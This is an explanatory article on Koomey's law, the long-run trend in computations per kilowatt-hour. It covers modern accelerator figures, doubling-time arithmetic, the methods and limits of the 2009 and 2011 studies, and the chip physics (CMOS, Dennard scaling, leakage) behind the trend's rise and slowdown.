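# Koomey's law: the long-run trend in computations per kilowatt-hour

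## What is Koomey's law, and what does it measure?

Koomey's law is the observation that the number of computations a computer can complete per kilowatt-hour of electricity has grown exponentially since the first electronic machines of the 1940s. The number doubled about every 1.6 years until about 2000, and about every 2.6 years after that. The law is named after Jonathan Koomey, a researcher on the energy use of information technology. In *Implications of Historical Trends in the Electrical Efficiency of Computing* (2011), Koomey, Berard and colleagues reported the faster rate for machines built from 1946 to 2009. In *Our latest on energy efficiency of computing over time* (2016), Koomey explained that the slower rate came from reanalyzing the same data with the years after 2000 treated separately.

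Both rates are slopes of lines fitted to data on machines that engineers built, and no principle of physics fixes them. The slope changed around 2000, when the engineering changed. Koomey's law, like Moore's law, is an empirical regularity.

Moore's law is Gordon Moore's observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Koomey's law measures computations per unit of electricity, so a chip with twice the transistors can fit Moore's law even if it uses twice the power and does no more work per kilowatt-hour. In 1965 Moore wrote that the number of components doubled every year, and in 1975 he revised this to every two years. Koomey and colleagues point out that Moore never stated the popular version, in which computing performance doubles every 18 months. That version fits the record of personal computers well, and the two laws are easy to confuse because 18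 months is close to the 1.6-year doubling time in Koomey's law.

### Units, and a modern chip as an example

Power is the rate at which a machine uses energy, and one watt is one joule per second. A kilowatt-hour is the energy a 1,000-watt device uses in an hour, or 1,000 × 3,600 = 3.6 million joules.

Chip makers and supercomputer rankings rarely quote computations per kilowatt-hour. They quote FLOP/s per watt, where a FLOP is a floating-point operation, such as one addition or multiplication of two numbers held in the computer's version of scientific notation. The seconds cancel:

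(operations ÷ second) ÷ (joules ÷ second) = operations ÷ joule

So FLOP/s per watt and operations per joule are the same quantity, and multiplying by 3.6 million turns either into operations per kilowatt-hour.

Computations per kilowatt-hour are easy to calculate for the MI350X, an accelerator that the chipmaker AMD launched in June 2025. Accelerators are chips for highly parallel arithmetic, and most AI runs on them. The MI350X's rated power is exactly 1,000 watts, so it uses one kilowatt-hour in an hour. Its peak speed on 16-bit numbers is 2.3 PFLOP/s, or 2.3 × 10¹⁵ operations per second. Over 3,600 seconds, that gives about 8.3 × 10¹⁸ operations per kilowatt-hour, or 2.3 × 10¹² per joule. Each operation uses a little under half a trillionth of a joule.

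That answer depends heavily on the number format, meaning how many bits the chip uses to represent each number. Fewer bits mean less precision and less energy per operation. The table compares the MI350X in three formats with two other recent accelerators: the MI355X, which AMD launched on the same day, and Rubin, for which NVIDIA published preliminary figures in June 2026.

| Chip | Number format | Peak speed | Power | Operations per joule | Operations per kilowatt-hour |
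|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI350X | FP64 (64 bits) | 72.1 TFLOP/s | 1,000 W | 7.2 × 10¹⁰ | 2.6 × 10¹⁷ |
| MI350X | FP16 (16 bits) | 2.3 PFLOP/s | 1,000 W | 2.3 × 10¹² | 8.3 × 10¹⁸ |
| MI350X | FP4 (4 bits) | 9.2 PFLOP/s | 1,000 W | 9.2 × 10¹² | 3.3 × 10¹⁹ |
| MI355X | FP16 | 2.5 PFLOP/s | 1,400 W | 1.8 × 10¹² | 6.4 × 10¹⁸ |
| Rubin | FP16 | 4 PFLOP/s | 1,800 W | 2.2 × 10¹² | 8.0 × 10¹⁸ |

The same chip is nearly 130 times as efficient in FP4 as in FP64. A trend line that switches formats will therefore show a gain that comes partly from the switch. The MI355X belongs to the same generation as the MI350X but has a faster clock. It is about 9% faster overall and is rated for 40% more power, so it does less arithmetic per joule.

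Makers also advertise speeds that assume "sparsity", a fixed pattern of zeros in the data that the chip can skip. The table leaves sparsity out. For the MI350X, sparsity doubles the FP16 figure to 4.6 PFLOP/s. NVIDIA's headline speed for Rubin, 50 PFLOP/s, combines four-bit numbers with sparsity and is 12.5 times the figure in the table. The table's figures are all theoretical peaks, and real programs achieve less. They also can't be plotted with the 2011 data without adjustment, because that study took its computing speeds mainly from a historical index by the economist William Nordhaus, not from counts of floating-point operations.

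### Doubling times and yearly growth

If efficiency doubles every T years, then after t years it has multiplied by 2^(t/T). Setting t to one year gives the yearly growth rate:

yearly growth = 2^(1/T) − 1

| Doubling time | Yearly growth in computations per kilowatt-hour | Yearly fall in energy per computation | Growth over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.57 years | about 56% | about 36% | 83-fold |
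| 2.0 years | about 41% | about 29% | 32-fold |
| 2.6 years | about 31% | about 23% | 14-fold |

The first row uses the unrounded figure from the 2011 study. The second column shows the increase in computations per kilowatt-hour, and the third shows the same progress as a decrease in energy per computation. If a kilowatt-hour supports 56% more computations, each computation needs 1 ÷ 1.56 as much energy as before, a drop of 36%. Confusing the two percentages considerably overstates or understates the pace.

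A one-year difference in doubling time compounds into a large gap. In Electronic Design in 2016, Koomey and Sam Naffziger of AMD wrote that computations per kilowatt-hour grow 100-fold per decade when they double every 1.5 years, and 16-fold when they double every 2.5 years. These gains are somewhat higher than those in the table because Koomey and Naffziger rounded the doubling times. They put the total gain from the mid-1940s to 2000 at more than ten billion-fold, or 33 to 34 doublings.

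### Full load and typical use

Both rates in Koomey's law refer to peak-output efficiency, the efficiency of a machine running flat out:

peak-output efficiency = computations completed in an hour at full load ÷ kilowatt-hours used in that hour

This is a well-defined quantity, and researchers can calculate it for a machine from 1950 as well as for a new one. It excludes the electricity a machine uses when idle or lightly loaded, which is how most computers spend most of their time. Koomey and colleagues reported in 2011 that servers in ordinary businesses came close to full load only 5 to 15% of the time, and desktops and laptops usually even less often. According to the article in Electronic Design, most computers run at their peak just 1–2% of the time, though that figure comes from a commercial battery-life test used as a proxy for real use.

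Typical-use efficiency covers the idle hours too:

typical-use efficiency = computations completed in a year of normal use ÷ kilowatt-hours used in that year

Peak-output efficiency and typical-use efficiency can change by very different amounts. Suppose a laptop draws 30 watts at full load and 5 watts when idle, and computes for 2 hours out of every 100. Over those 100 hours it uses 60 watt-hours while computing and 490 while idle, for a total of 550. If engineers halve the full-load power without slowing the machine, peak-output efficiency doubles, but total energy use falls only about 5%, to 520 watt-hours. If they cut idle power to 1 watt and leave full-load power alone, peak-output efficiency stays the same, but the total falls to 158 watt-hours and typical-use efficiency rises to about three and a half times its original level.

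The limiting case is an "energy-proportional" computer, whose power use is exactly proportional to its workload, falling to zero when idle. The distinction disappears for such a machine because every computation uses the same amount of energy at any load. The distinction also matters less for the largest cloud companies, which keep their servers much busier than ordinary businesses do.

Typical-use efficiency is more relevant to a laptop's electricity bill but much harder to measure, because nobody has produced a generally accepted profile of how many computations a computer performs in a year of ordinary use. In Electronic Design, Koomey and Naffziger therefore proposed a substitute that divides an index of the machine's maximum speed by an index of its average electricity use over the year, with both indices set to the same base year. The substitute assumes that people keep their machines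 equally busy over time and that the work done grows as fast as the maximum speed. This is generous, because someone who buys a laptop twice as fast and goes on writing the same emails gets no more computing out of it, yet the speed index doubles. Even without this problem, the two measures count computations and energy differently, so only their rates of change can be compared, not their absolute values.

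### Chip, machine and data centre

Measured efficiency also depends on which components' power use is counted. A chip's rating covers the chip and the board it is mounted on. A complete server adds disks, network cards and losses in its power supply, and these parts do not necessarily improve as fast as the processor. The historical series behind Koomey's law uses the power of whole machines, so comparing it with a chip's data sheet makes the chip look too efficient.

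For large systems, the standard source is the Green500, which ranks supercomputers by FLOP/s per watt on HPL, a benchmark that solves a very large system of linear equations. The most efficient machine in TOP500's *Green500 June 2026* (2026) is KAIROS, at the University of Toulouse, with 73.28 GFLOP/s per watt. That is about 2.6 × 10¹⁷ operations per kilowatt-hour, roughly one-thirtieth of the FP16 figure for the MI350X. Most of the gap comes from the number format rather than the extra equipment in a supercomputer. HPL uses 64-bit arithmetic, and the MI350X's own rating in that format is also about 2.6 × 10¹⁷, although the match is a coincidence because KAIROS uses NVIDIA chips. Among systems built from identical parts, efficiency also tends to fall slightly as the system grows.

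A data centre needs further electricity for cooling and for distributing power around the building. Power usage effectiveness, or PUE, captures this overhead:

PUE = total electricity of the data centre ÷ electricity of its computing equipment

The Green Grid, an industry group, developed the PUE ratio, which ISO/IEC (2026) now define in an international standard. Its lowest possible value is 1.0. At a PUE of 1.2, every kilowatt-hour of computing comes with another 0.2 kilowatt-hours for cooling, fans, pumps and distribution losses (Koomey, *Reviewing fleet average onsite water and infrastructure energy efficiency*, 2026). *The growing PUE advantage of larger data centers* (Uptime Institute, 2026) reports an average of 1.52 in the institute's latest survey of operators, or 1.36 when larger sites are given more weight. It also reports that new large facilities routinely achieve 1.3 or lower,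 according to their operators.

Computations per kilowatt-hour for the whole building equal the figure for the computing equipment divided by the PUE. Gains from improving the PUE are limited because it cannot fall below 1.0. A data centre that went from 1.52 to 1.0 would get 52% more computing from each kilowatt-hour, about as much as 19 months of hardware progress at the post-2000 rate. PUE can also worsen while a site's total electricity use falls. If new servers cut computing electricity from 100 units to 50 while the overhead falls only from 20 to 15, total use drops from 120 units to 65, but the PUE rises from 1.2 to 1.3.

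### From efficiency to total electricity

Efficiency and electricity use are tied together by an identity:

electricity used = computations performed ÷ computations per kilowatt-hour

The first term on the right is service demand, the amount of computing people ask for. The second must be the average efficiency of the machines in use, including idle hours. Using the peak-output figure for the newest chip gives a result that is far too low. If the efficiency figure covers only the computing equipment, the result must be multiplied by the PUE to cover the whole building.

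Electricity use rises whenever demand for computing grows faster than efficiency. If demand doubles every year and efficiency doubles every 1.57 years, electricity use grows about 29% a year and reaches about 12 times its starting level after a decade. If efficiency instead doubles every 2.6 years, electricity use grows about 53% a year and reaches 71 times its starting level over the same period.

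Koomey and colleagues found that the speed of a typical PC and its computations per kilowatt-hour both doubled about every 1.5 years, so the power one PC used at full load stayed roughly constant. Total PC electricity use should therefore have grown in line with the number of PCs, which doubled about every three years, from about 2 million in 1980 to 1.2 billion in 2008. The researchers warned that this estimate was too simple for recent years. Laptops, which needed a third to a fifth of the power of a comparable desktop, were replacing desktops, flat screens had replaced cathode-ray tubes, and the US government's Energy Star programme had cut the power that idle machines used. Peak-output efficiency is measured only at full load, so it does not reflect the savings from idle machines.

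The same identity applies to a single task, such as one answer from a chatbot. The energy used equals the number of computations the task needs divided by computations per kilowatt-hour. Better software can reduce the number of computations needed on the same hardware, and a more demanding model can increase it faster than the hardware improves. Koomey's law covers only computations per kilowatt-hour. *Our analysis of the electricity intensity of networks was published last month* (Koomey, 2017) describes the trend as showing mainly the effect of progress in hardware. Because the identity is true by definition, it can't show whether more efficient computation leads people to use more of it.

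## How was the doubling every 1.6 years found, and how solid is it?

The doubling time of 1.57 years first appeared in *Assessing Trends in the Electrical Efficiency of Computation over Time* (2009), a report to Microsoft and Intel by Koomey, Berard and colleagues, who revised it into the 2011 article. Koomey originally wanted to extend earlier work on the cost, energy use and speed of servers to computers in general, according to *Assessing trends in the electrical efficiency of computation over time* (Koomey, 2010), his slides for a talk at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. Koomey then found that the economist William Nordhaus had already covered speed and cost, and turned to speed and energy.

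The method uses each machine's speed and power use at full load. In the 2009 report, ENIAC, the US Army's vacuum-tube computer of 1946, has a speed of 18.2 computations per second, or about 65,500 an hour. It used 150 kilowatt-hours in an hour, so it did 437 computations per kilowatt-hour. A 2008 MacBook did 13.3 billion computations per second at 28 watts, or 1.7 × 10¹⁵ per kilowatt-hour, nearly four trillion times as many as ENIAC.

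### Where the speeds came from

Nordhaus (2007), in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, wanted to compare computers with people calculating by hand, so the index starts from a person. Someone who adds two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiplies two in 80 seconds has roughly one unit of computer power. No single test suits both that person and a modern PC, and Nordhaus linked several measures into a chain:

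- For the adding machines in use before about 1944, the index uses the time needed for an addition.
- From the Second World War to about 1975 it relies mainly on a formula by Kenneth Knight of the RAND Corporation. The formula gives credit for a large memory and for long "words" (the groups of digits a machine handles at once), as well as for fast calculation and fast input and output.
- For later machines it uses benchmarks, which time a computer on a set of programs. The SPEC benchmark of 2000 included chess, file compression and a simulation from quantum physics.

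Koomey and colleagues took machines from Nordhaus's list wherever they could find a power measurement, and left out the rest. They then added 36 machines of their own, all from 1984 or later, and rated all but one of them by comparison with a Dell computer on the list:

speed of new machine = speed of reference machine × (benchmark score of new machine ÷ benchmark score of reference machine)

An HP Pavilion from 2001, for example, scored 2,101 on a measure of theoretical speed, and the reference Dell scored 2,333. Nordhaus had put the Dell at 1,835 million computations per second, so the ratio of the scores gives 1,652 million for the Pavilion. At 51 watts, that is 1.17 × 10¹⁴ computations per kilowatt-hour. The 2011 article raised the number of added machines to 40.

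### Where the power figures came from

The power rating printed on a computer's power supply is usually two to three times what the machine draws, so the researchers accepted only measured power. For machines up to the early 1960s, they relied on US Army surveys of computer installations. Many later figures came from laboratories and manufacturers, and Koomey measured others with a meter at Microsoft's computer archives, at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and in the basement of Koomey's in-laws. The collector Erik Klein let Koomey measure an Altair 8800 (a kit computer from 1975), an Apple II and an Osborne 1. Koomey opened 15 browser windows in quick succession to push a newer PC to full load.

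Many of these measurements needed adjusting. Some studies had recorded only idle power, so the researchers added 20 watts to several machines from around 2001. For others they used the highest power drawn while starting up. They subtracted five watts for the screens of two laptops. For three PCs with powerful graphics chips, they counted the electricity the chips used but not the computing they did, which makes the machines look less efficient than they were. ENIAC's power is also uncertain, because a newspaper report from 1946 gave 150 kilowatts and a later Army survey gave 174, apparently after modifications. These problems matter little beside a gain in the trillions, but more when comparing machines a few years apart.

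### The fitted line

An exponential trend becomes a straight line if the vertical axis is logarithmic. The researchers therefore took the natural logarithm of each machine's efficiency and fitted a line by ordinary least squares:

ln(computations per kilowatt-hour) = m × year + B

doubling time = ln 2 ÷ m

The fit to all 76 machines in the 2009 report gave an m of 0.440, so the doubling time is 0.693 ÷ 0.440 = 1.57 years. The table also shows the fits for shorter periods. Its last column converts the report's 95% confidence intervals for m into doubling times.

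| Period | Machines | Doubling time | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1946–2009 | 76 | 1.57 years | 1.53–1.62 |
| 1946–1958 (vacuum tubes) | 10 | 1.35 years | 0.94–2.4 |
| 1958–1963 (change to transistors) | 19 | 1.18 years | 0.59–460 |
| 1963–1981 | 5 | 1.55 years | 1.1–2.5 |
| 1981–2009 | 45 | 1.53 years | 1.44–1.63 |
| 1981–2009, PCs only | 31 | 1.49 years | 1.39–1.61 |

The 2011 article repeats the doubling times of 1.57 years for the whole period and 1.35 years for the tube era. Its series for personal computers now includes the Altair and so starts in 1975, and the doubling time for that series becomes 1.52 years.

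Koomey and colleagues concluded that efficiency rose quickly in the tube era, faster still during the change to transistors, and more slowly while engineers built computers from discrete transistors (separate components wired together). The data support this history only weakly. The tube-era rate rests on ten machines, and its range easily includes 1.57 years. The range for the change to transistors is so wide that the fit barely constrains the pace. The 1963–1981 rate rests on five machines, the last of which is an IBM PC with a microprocessor. Its doubling time of 1.55 years is slow only compared with the two earlier periods.

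The fits for subperiods are also odd. The report gives a doubling time of 1.28 years for 1946–1981 and 1.53 years for 1981–2009, both shorter than the 1.6 years for the whole record. This can happen because separately fitted lines need not meet. In 1981, the earlier line is more than 13 times higher than the later one. The earlier line relies heavily on large computers and the later one starts with home and office PCs, so the change in the kind of machine probably explains part of the gap.

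The long-run rate agrees with the gain that Koomey and Sam Naffziger later cited in Electronic Design, more than ten billion-fold between the mid-1940s and 2000. At one doubling every 1.57 years, the 54 years from 1946 to 2000 give 34.4 doublings, or a factor of about 23 billion. Rounding the doubling time to 1.6 years gives 14 billion. Comparing ENIAC directly with the table's only machine from 2000, a Gateway PC, gives a larger factor, about 200 billion, because ENIAC lies well below the fitted line and the Gateway well above it.

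### Comparing ENIAC with a laptop

The research group AI Impacts, in *Electrical efficiency of computing*, repeated the trend but noted that it did not know how the researchers had measured "computations". The doubt is reasonable because a computation here is a unit on Nordhaus's index, not a particular operation. MIT Technology Review's *A New and Improved Moore's Law* (2011) puts ENIAC's speed at a few hundred calculations per second, compared with 18.2 in the 2009 table. Changing the unit would multiply every machine's score by the same factor, so it would not affect the doubling time. But a gradual change in the unit's meaning, as one measure replaced another, could distort it.

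Nordhaus tested for drift by going back to plain arithmetic. On a 1.7 GHz Dell, a short program did 100 billion multiplications in 60 seconds and a trillion additions in 315 seconds. Nordhaus put these times into a formula by the roboticist Hans Moravec:

computer power = [6 + log₂(memory) + word length ÷ 2] ÷ [(7 × addition time + multiplication time) ÷ 8]

The numerator is an estimate of how much information the machine handles in each instruction. The denominator is the average time per instruction, assuming seven additions for every multiplication. This formula gives the Dell 4.7 × 10¹¹ times the power of a person with pencil and paper, and the chained index gives 4.1 × 10¹¹, a difference of 15%, which is tiny over such a range. But this comparison covers only addition and multiplication on one machine, and people use computers for much else.

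Nordhaus's index agreed less closely with WorldBench, a set of PC tests from the magazine PC World, over a shorter period. Between 1992 and 2002, computing power per dollar grew 62% a year on the index and 52% on WorldBench (both continuously compounded). The two samples contained different machines, which may explain some of the gap. If the index overstated the growth of speed by ten percentage points a year throughout, the doubling time for efficiency would be about 2.0 years instead of 1.57. Nordhaus suspected that the index instead understated progress, because early computers could not run modern tasks at all, so an index built on today's tasks would show even faster growth.

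One large error in the index would distort the doubling time less than a steady drift would. The record from 1946 to 2009 contains about 40 doublings. If the index were off by a factor of ten in comparing a laptop's speed with ENIAC's, the true number would be about 37 or 43, and the doubling time about 1.7 or 1.45 years. Efficiency would still have doubled about every year and a half, but the second decimal place of the estimate would be unreliable.

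### Which machines are in the data

The researchers included machines for which both power measurements and speed ratings were available. They did not draw a random sample, pick the most efficient model of each year or weight machines by sales. Coverage is therefore uneven: 28 machines date from 1946–1963, only three from 1964–1980, 15 from 1981–1999 and 30 from 2000–2009. Nordhaus found that the price of computing fell unusually slowly in the 1970s and could not explain why. The efficiency data include only two machines from that decade, a PDP-11 minicomputer and a Cray supercomputer, which are too few to show whether energy use followed the same course.

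The kind of machine also changes over time. Almost everything before 1964 is a large institutional computer, every machine from 1981 to 1991 is a PC, and the last years of the data include desktops, laptops, servers and a supercomputer. In the 2010 slides, Koomey listed possible differences between these classes as a subject for future work.

The machines from around 1960 show how much the choice matters. Koomey and colleagues noted that the most and least efficient computers of 1959–1961 were about two orders of magnitude apart. They linked this to the change from tubes to transistors, but that change can't account for the spread, because the machines at both extremes used transistors. The IBM 1620 of 1960 managed 120,000 computations per kilowatt-hour, and the IBM 7030 of 1961 managed 17.4 million, about 145 times as many. Efficiency did jump when transistors arrived, from about 110,000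 for the last tube machine in the table, the UNIVAC 1105 of 1958, to between 1.4 and 8.6 million for three of the four transistor machines from 1959.

These differences in efficiency came mostly from the machines' size and purpose. IBM's 7090, a large scientific computer, drew 14 times as much power as the little 1620 but was about 1,000 times as fast on Nordhaus's index. Some of that gap may come from the index, since Knight's formula gives lower scores to machines with small memories. Either way, machines available in 1960 could differ in efficiency by as much as a decade of progress at the average rate. Comparing one machine from 1960 with one from 1965 could therefore show rapid growth or none. The PDP-8 minicomputer of 1965 performed 6.1 million computations per kilowatt-hour, fewer than the 7030 four years earlier.

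### How one line hid a change of pace

The fitted line has an R² of 0.983, meaning that it accounts for 98.3% of the variation in the logarithm of efficiency. This value is high mainly because efficiency rose more than a trillionfold, and a typical machine's distance from the line, a factor of about 3.4, is small compared with that rise. A high R² does not show that efficiency improved at a constant pace.

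If the doubling time had lengthened from 1.57 to 2.6 years in 2000, the efficiency of new machines would have grown 11-fold by 2009 instead of 53-fold. On a chart that covers nearly 13 powers of ten, this roughly fivefold shortfall would take up about a twentieth of the height.

The 2009 data contain such a bend. All 16 machines from 2000–2004 lie above the fitted line, and 13 of the 14 from 2005–2009 lie below it. Separate fits give a doubling time of about 1.6 years for the 46 machines built before 2000 and about 2.6 years for the 30 built from 2000 on, with a 95% range of 2.1 to 3.3 years. This is the slower rate that Koomey later reported. The slowdown doesn't show up in the single fit because the deviations above and below the line almost cancel, and because the slope depends mainly on the distance between a cluster of machines from around 1960 and another from after 2000.

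Some of the bend comes from how the researchers rated speed. They compared the 1999–2004 machines they added with a Dell from 2000, and the 2005–2009 machines with a Dell from 2006. The newer Dell had 20 times the theoretical speed of the older one but only nine times the speed on Nordhaus's index, so from 2005 on, the same theoretical speed translated into less than half as many computations per second. They rated a 2004 Dell Optiplex with a theoretical score of 12,249 at 9,632 million computations per second, but a custom-built 2005 PC with a score of 13,882 at only 4,906 million.

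Rating all the added machines from 2000–2009 against the older Dell, by theoretical speed, would shorten the doubling time for those years from 2.6 to about 1.85 years, but the figure for the whole 63 years would barely change, from 1.57 to about 1.55. The researchers had a good reason to switch, because Nordhaus's ratings for these years are based on benchmark programs, and theoretical speed may have risen faster than useful speed. But the 2009 table alone isn't enough to determine how much efficiency growth slowed. Koomey also had AMD's data for 2008–2016, which supported the slower rate and fell on almost the same line.

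*Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (2026) still gives a single doubling time of 1.57 years as Koomey's law, though it adds that the trend is flattening.

### Funding, and an earlier law for signal processors

Microsoft and Intel funded the study with grants, and each employed one of its four authors, Stephen Berard at Microsoft and Henry Wong at Intel. Both companies had an interest in showing rapid efficiency gains. Readers can check the slope themselves, because the 2009 report lists the speed, power and sources for every machine. Koomey and colleagues also saw "every reason to believe" that the trends would last at least another five to ten years, but this forecast deserves more caution because they did not report a separate fit for the newest machines.

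Gene Frantz, an engineer at Texas Instruments, had earlier described a similar trend for digital signal processors, chips that handle signals such as sound. In Frantz's account in Embedded Computing Design's *Warming up to body heat* (2018), a hearing-aid maker asked for more of the company's "three-volt" chips. Texas Instruments sold only five-volt chips, but the customer had been running them successfully at three volts. Frantz began to treat low power as a selling point and drew a chart, "Gene's law", on which the power needed for one multiplication and addition halved every 18 months. Frantz showed the chart at a conference in 2005, four years before the report by Koomey and colleagues. According to eeNews Europe's *Panel debates keeping up with 'Gene's Law'*, a panel moderator at a major chip conference restated the law as a doubling of energy efficiency per function every 18 months.

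Gene's law gives Koomey's law some support, because Frantz found nearly the same rate of improvement in a different kind of chip. However, Frantz tracked one operation on one class of processor, while Koomey and colleagues covered whole computers, from room-sized machines to laptops.

### What the researchers used the trend for

The researchers were most interested in battery-powered devices. Koomey's slides include an alternative title, "Why we can expect ever more amazing mobile computing devices in coming decades". Batteries had improved far more slowly than chips, so progress in mobile computing depended on getting more computations from the same charge. Koomey and colleagues described two ways to use the gain. The power needed by a device with a fixed job, such as a sensor, would halve every year and a half, so the device could shrink. A laptop could instead double its speed over the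 same period with the same battery life.

These projections extend the old pace into the future, and they cover only the energy used for computing, not the energy used by the screen or during idle hours.

The researchers did not present the trend as a forecast of total electricity use. They wrote that a complete estimate would combine counts of each type of machine with measured power in every operating mode, including idle and sleep. Koomey's separate work on data centres, which MIT Technology Review reported alongside the efficiency study, found that their worldwide electricity use rose about 56% between 2005 and 2010, even though new machines did far more computing per kilowatt-hour.

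## Why did efficiency rise so fast, and why did the rise slow?

Efficiency rose quickly because the changes that made computers faster also reduced the energy of each operation. Engineers made vacuum-tube machines faster by using smaller tubes, lower currents and circuits with less capacitance, so that less charge had to move each time a signal changed, which also saved power. Koomey and colleagues add that engineers had another reason to limit power, because heat made tubes unreliable, and that the cost of electricity probably mattered less. Transistors then replaced tubes and used much less power, and by about 1970 computer makers were using integrated circuits, which hold many transistors on one piece of silicon. According to the National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011), every step from relays to tubes, transistors and integrated circuits lowered both the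 energy and the cost per function.

After that, most of the gain came from making transistors smaller.

### The energy of one switch

A digital chip represents 1 and 0 as a high and a low voltage on a wire. To change a 0 to a 1, the chip must charge the wire, and the transistors connected to it, up to the supply voltage V. Capacitance, C, is the charge they hold per volt, so the power supply must deliver a charge of C × V. It delivers that charge at voltage V, which takes an energy of:

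switching energy = CV²

Half of this energy turns into heat while the wire charges, and the other half when it discharges back to 0. If the circuit goes through this cycle f times a second, then:

switching power = CV²f

Voltage is squared in both formulas, so a circuit that runs at 1 volt instead of 5 uses 1/25 of the energy per switch. Frequency affects power but not the energy per switch, so a faster clock makes a chip hotter but does not by itself change the number of computations per kilowatt-hour.

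These formulas describe CMOS, the type of circuit that most processor designers adopted by the mid-1980s. CMOS pairs two kinds of transistor, one of which blocks the current whenever the other conducts, so current flows only while a signal is changing. The older nMOS circuits drew current about half the time, even when no signal was changing. The National Research Council estimates that CMOS cut the power needed for a computation more than 30-fold, assuming that a typical circuit spends about 1% of its time switching. Horowitz, Alon and colleagues (2005), in *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS*, assume longer switching times and put the saving for a whole processor at roughly tenfold.

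### Dennard scaling

In *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions* (1974), Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues worked out how to shrink a transistor without changing how it behaves. In a MOSFET, the kind of transistor used in CMOS, a voltage on an electrode called the gate lets current flow through a channel beneath it. A thin insulating layer separates the gate from the channel. If engineers shorten only the channel, the gate starts to lose control of the current.

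The IBM researchers solved this by dividing the voltages and every dimension, including the thickness of the insulator, by the same factor κ. They also multiplied the concentration of impurities added to the silicon by κ. Because voltage and distance shrink by the same factor, the electric field (volts per metre) stays the same, so charges move as fast as before over a shorter distance.

Dennard and colleagues tested the rule with κ = 5 by comparing a transistor of the usual commercial design, with an insulator 100 nanometres thick, to one with a 20-nanometre insulator. When they divided the voltage and current scales by five, the measurements for the small transistor closely matched those for the large one. Under their rules, a fivefold shrink reduces the energy of a switch by a factor of 5³, or 125.

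Chipmakers took smaller steps, typically shrinking dimensions to 0.7 of their previous size with each generation of manufacturing technology. Borkar (1999), in *Design Challenges of Technology Scaling*, works through one such step, taking every quantity as 1 before the shrink:

- Capacitance is proportional to area divided by insulator thickness, so it falls to 0.7 × 0.7 ÷ 0.7 = 0.7.
- Switching energy, CV², falls to 0.7 × 0.7² = 0.34.
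- Each switch takes 0.7 times as long, so the clock can run 1 ÷ 0.7 = 1.43 times as fast.
- The power of one circuit, CV²f, falls to 0.34 × 1.43 = 0.49.
- The area of one circuit falls to 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, so about twice as many fit in the same space.
- Power per unit of area is 0.49 ÷ 0.49 = 1, the same as before.

A new chip of the same size could therefore hold twice as many transistors and run them 43% faster without producing more heat. It would do about 2.9 times as much work with the same power. The rule that power per unit of area stays constant is called Dennard scaling.

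The rule also implies a doubling time for efficiency. A gain of 2.9 times is 1.54 doublings, so:

doubling time = length of a generation ÷ 1.54

If a generation lasts two years, efficiency doubles every 1.3 years. If it lasts two and a half years, efficiency doubles every 1.6 years, the rate that Koomey and colleagues measured. Two and a half years is within Borkar's estimate of two to three years per generation. The theory's agreement with the measured trend is partly a coincidence, though, because for much of the period chipmakers did not reduce voltage as the rule required.

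### What happened to voltage before 2000

Horowitz and colleagues found that processors ran at 5 volts for four generations, from the early 1980s to the mid-1990s, while the smallest features on a chip shrank from 2 micrometres to 0.5. Chipmakers kept the voltage fixed so that new chips would work in existing systems. Voltage then fell roughly in line with feature size, which would put it at about 1.3 volts by the 130-nanometre generation (engineers name generations after a nominal feature size). In Borkar's data for Intel, voltage started to fall slightly earlier, at 0.8 micrometres.

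Dennard, Cai and Kumar (2006) examined a longer record in *A Perspective on Today's Scaling Challenges and Possible Future Directions* and found that voltage had fallen with the square root of channel length. In a typical generation, that reduces voltage to 0.84 of its previous value instead of 0.7, and switching energy to 0.49 instead of 0.34. Efficiency would then double only every 1.9 years with two-year generations, or every 2.4 years with 2.5-year generations, and both are slower than the measured rate.

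The change from nMOS to CMOS could account for much of the difference. Between the 2-micrometre generation at 5 volts and the 130-nanometre generation at 1.3 volts, feature size and the square of the voltage each fell about 15-fold. If capacitance fell in line with feature size, switching energy fell about 230-fold. Over roughly 20 years, that is one doubling of efficiency every two and a half years. A further 10- to 30-fold saving from CMOS shortens the doubling time to 1.6–1.8 years.

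This estimate is rough because it ignores changes in processor design and covers only chips, while Koomey and colleagues measured whole computers. But it suggests that about a third of the doublings in those two decades came from a change in circuit type that chipmakers could make only once. So the old pace would have been hard to keep up after 2000 even if voltage had kept falling.

### Why voltage stopped falling

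A transistor turns on when the gate voltage passes a level called the threshold voltage. Below the threshold, an energy barrier keeps electrons from crossing the channel, but it never stops all of them. Heat gives electrons a range of energies, and a few always have enough to get over. The resulting leakage current depends exponentially on the threshold voltage:

leakage current ∝ e^(−threshold voltage ÷ (α × kT/q))

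Here k is Boltzmann's constant, T is the absolute temperature and q is the charge of an electron. At room temperature kT/q is about 26 millivolts. The factor α reflects how well the gate controls the barrier. It is typically about 1.3 and would be 1 for a perfect gate.

To cut leakage tenfold, engineers must raise the threshold by 2.3 × 1.3 × 26 = 78 millivolts. Even with a perfect gate they would need 60 millivolts at room temperature, and a hot chip needs more. Borkar used 80 millivolts at 30 °C and 100 millivolts at 100 °C. The transistor's size does not appear in the exponent, so shrinking a transistor does not make it switch off more sharply.

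Transistors leaked almost no current when threshold voltages were high, historically about 800 millivolts according to the National Research Council. But if leakage grows tenfold for each 100-millivolt drop in the threshold, lowering it from 800 to 300 millivolts increases leakage 100,000-fold. Borkar projected that, starting from a threshold of 450 millivolts in the 0.25-micrometre generation, a chip's leakage power would grow about fivefold per generation while its switching power stayed constant.

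Chipmakers could have lowered the supply voltage without lowering the threshold, but the transistors would have switched more slowly. The current through a switched-on transistor is roughly proportional to the gap between the supply voltage and the threshold. Suppose the supply is 1 volt and the threshold is 0.3 volts. Cutting the supply to 0.7 volts narrows the gap from 0.7 to 0.4 volts, which reduces the current by 43%. The transistor has 30% less charge to move, but it takes about 23% longer to switch.

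Designers therefore have to balance leakage against switching energy. A higher threshold voltage reduces leakage, but the chip then needs a higher supply voltage to run at the same speed, which increases switching energy. According to Horowitz and colleagues, total power is lowest when leakage is about 30% of switching power. On this view, designers of fast chips in the early 2000s deliberately accepted high leakage because it reduced total power.

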